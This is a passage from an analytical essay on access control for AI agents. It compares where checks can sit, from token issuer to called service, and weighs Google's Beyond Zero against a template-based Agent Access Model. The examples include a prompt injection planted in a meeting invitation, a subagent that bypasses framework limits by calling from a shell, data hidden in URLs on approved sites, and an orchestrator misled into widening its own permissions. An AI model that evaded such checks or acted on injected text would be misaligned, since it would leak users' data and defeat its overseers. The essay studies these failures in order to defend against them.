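Valente and Zalewski describe static rules that form a "floor" and always apply, with a reasoning engine that works on top of them at two speeds. The fast check compares attributes, such as a person's role and a document's sensitivity, and can block an action immediately. The slow check looks for patterns across many actions, such as someone opening far more files than their colleagues do. To save time during the fast check, AI systems work out many of the attributes beforehand from personnel records, project assignments and past behaviour. The engine therefore doesn't reason afresh about every call,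 though a reader of Silverlock's summary might assume it does.

In Valente and Zalewski's example, an agent called SalesGenie is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a confidential strategy document. Both the agent and the employee using it have valid credentials, and Google's older system would have allowed the access. Beyond Zero applies a rule that such documents require a matching work assignment. The employee's assignment, financial services accounts in one region, doesn't match, so the system asks her to confirm that she wanted the agent to open the document and to get approval from the team that owns it. If she doesn't, and a slower investigation finds further signs of misuse, the system restricts her access.

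A work assignment is a coarser standard than a request. The finance manager's job covers the whole ledger, so this rule would not stop her subagent from exporting the full year when she had asked only about March. Valente and Zalewski also want to collect the agent's prompts and plans so the system can check whether an access reflects what the user intended. They don't explain how the system would make this check or how often it would be right. Sending it prompts, personnel records and browsing behaviour also exposes much more private information than sending a task template.

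Permissions in the Agent Access Model can only shrink during a task. In Google's Beyond Zero they can also grow, and a person can often lift a restriction by answering a question or touching a security key. The assistant that needs the batched entries would therefore lose less time under Beyond Zero, but the manager would have to interrupt her work to answer these prompts and might soon approve them without reading them.

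Neither company has published measurements of how well its design works. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) report in *Going Beyond Zero* that early prototypes and deployments inside Google have improved misuse detection, but they give no figures.

### Five places to check a call

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place a check. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to get around than one close to the data. The table applies this trade-off to the places discussed so far and adds the token issuer, the server that grants the credentials.

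| Place | What information reaches it | What it can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token issuer | The requester's identity, the permissions requested, perhaps a task template | A token with more permissions than the task may have | Drops limits that the token cannot express, and takes no part in later calls |
| Framework | The manager's request, the subtask, the tool calls made through it | A tool or an argument that the task does not need | The agent goes around it, or a developer sets it up wrongly |
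| Gateway | The tool name, the arguments, the token, any purpose passed along | A call that breaks its rules, before the service receives it | Has no information about the purpose, or the call takes another route |
| Network | The destination and type of each connection | Connections to unlisted destinations, even from a shell | Data leave through a listed destination |
| Called service | The operation, the token, the data themselves | Any operation that the token does not cover, whatever its route | Accepts a valid token that an agent uses for the wrong purpose |

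Surapani and colleagues give an example of how much it matters where a limit is enforced. A user asks an assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. A gateway in front of the mail service receives a valid token and an outside recipient. Without information about the task, it has to block all outside mail or let this message through. A check in the framework can consider that the request came from an invitation and not from the user. But if the agent reaches the mail service by another route, only the service can refuse.

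Suppose the invoice subagent tries to export the whole year's ledger. It shares the assistant's token, whose scope includes ledger.export, and nobody has passed on the manager's purpose.

The token issuer granted ledger.export this morning, when the manager started the assistant, and it receives no notice of the export. It could have prevented the call only by issuing a narrower token for the subagent.

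The framework has the best chance of stopping the export. It can leave the export tool off the subagent's list, or run a script that rejects any month except March. Neither measure applies if the subagent finds the token and sends the request from a shell.

The gateway receives the name of the export tool, the year to export and a valid token. A fixed rule against exporting more than one month would stop the call, but it would also stop an export that the manager may want for her auditors next week. If the framework also sent a signed statement limiting the current task to March, the gateway could refuse the full-year export for this task and still allow the auditors' export later.

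The network check lets the request through because the subagent also needs the ledger's address for its ordinary searches. Once the subagent has the file, the check can block an upload to an unlisted address. Thakker warns that an agent can still hide data in a web address on an approved site, and that trusting a platform enough to approve it doesn't mean trusting everything people can write on it.

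Finally, the ledger finds ledger.export in the token and produces the file. It is the only one of the five that handles the entries, so it could refuse exports above a certain size or leave out the payroll entries. If the token had covered only invoices.read and ledger.read, the ledger would have refused the export whether the request came through the framework or from a shell. Narrowing the token is therefore the most dependable of these measures, as long as the subtask doesn't need exports. If the batched invoices require some exports, the limit has to be "March only", and the ledger has to be able to read and apply it.

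### Who supplies the purpose and who sets the upper limit

These strengths suggest a division of labour in which the framework supplies the purpose and an outside check sets an upper limit. Let B be the calls that the outside check would ever allow for this kind of task, and F the calls that fit the purpose according to the framework. The system then allows only

B ∩ F.

For the invoice subagent, B might contain reading and exporting the ledger and mailing colleagues, while F contains only reading the March records. The outside check blocks calls that no task of this kind needs, but the company depends on the framework to limit calls within B. Suppose the supplier's note leads the orchestrator to order an export for outside "auditors", and the framework accepts this as the purpose. The outside check still refuses the email, because B contains only mail to colleagues, but it allows the export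 of the whole year's ledger, which lies within B.

Surapani and colleagues come closest to endorsing this arrangement. They want checks at every layer because, in their view, no single layer has both the context of the task and control over access to the data. Thakker similarly advises letting the framework enforce a list of permitted commands but keeping network rules in the firewall and credentials in the identity system, so that those limits still apply if the agent gets around the list.

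Others disagree with parts of it. Schwartz would put the limit in each service rather than in a shared gateway. Tallam would not split the decision, because a check based only on the upper limit lacks part of the context. Valente and Zalewski want the outside system to judge intent as well, which makes it less dependent on the framework but also larger and harder to verify. Silverlock agrees that the limit belongs outside the model but would not let anyone's reading of the current request set it, because an attacker can influence that reading with the same text that misleads the agent. In the Agent Access Model, the purpose affects the limit only through the template.

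Silverlock's position is the safest of these for work that a company can describe in advance. A narrow template keeps B small, so less depends on the framework. But someone or something has to choose the template. In Silverlock's example, a scheduler does this every night without involving a model. The manager's assistant, however, receives requests in ordinary language. If the orchestrator chose the template, a misled orchestrator could pick the one for audit exports and raise its own limit. The manager could take a moment to choose from a list herself, which works if the list contains her task. Alternatively, a separate program that reads only her message could choose for her, but the upper limit would then be only as reliable as that program's interpretation of requests like "find out why the March invoices do not match the ledger".
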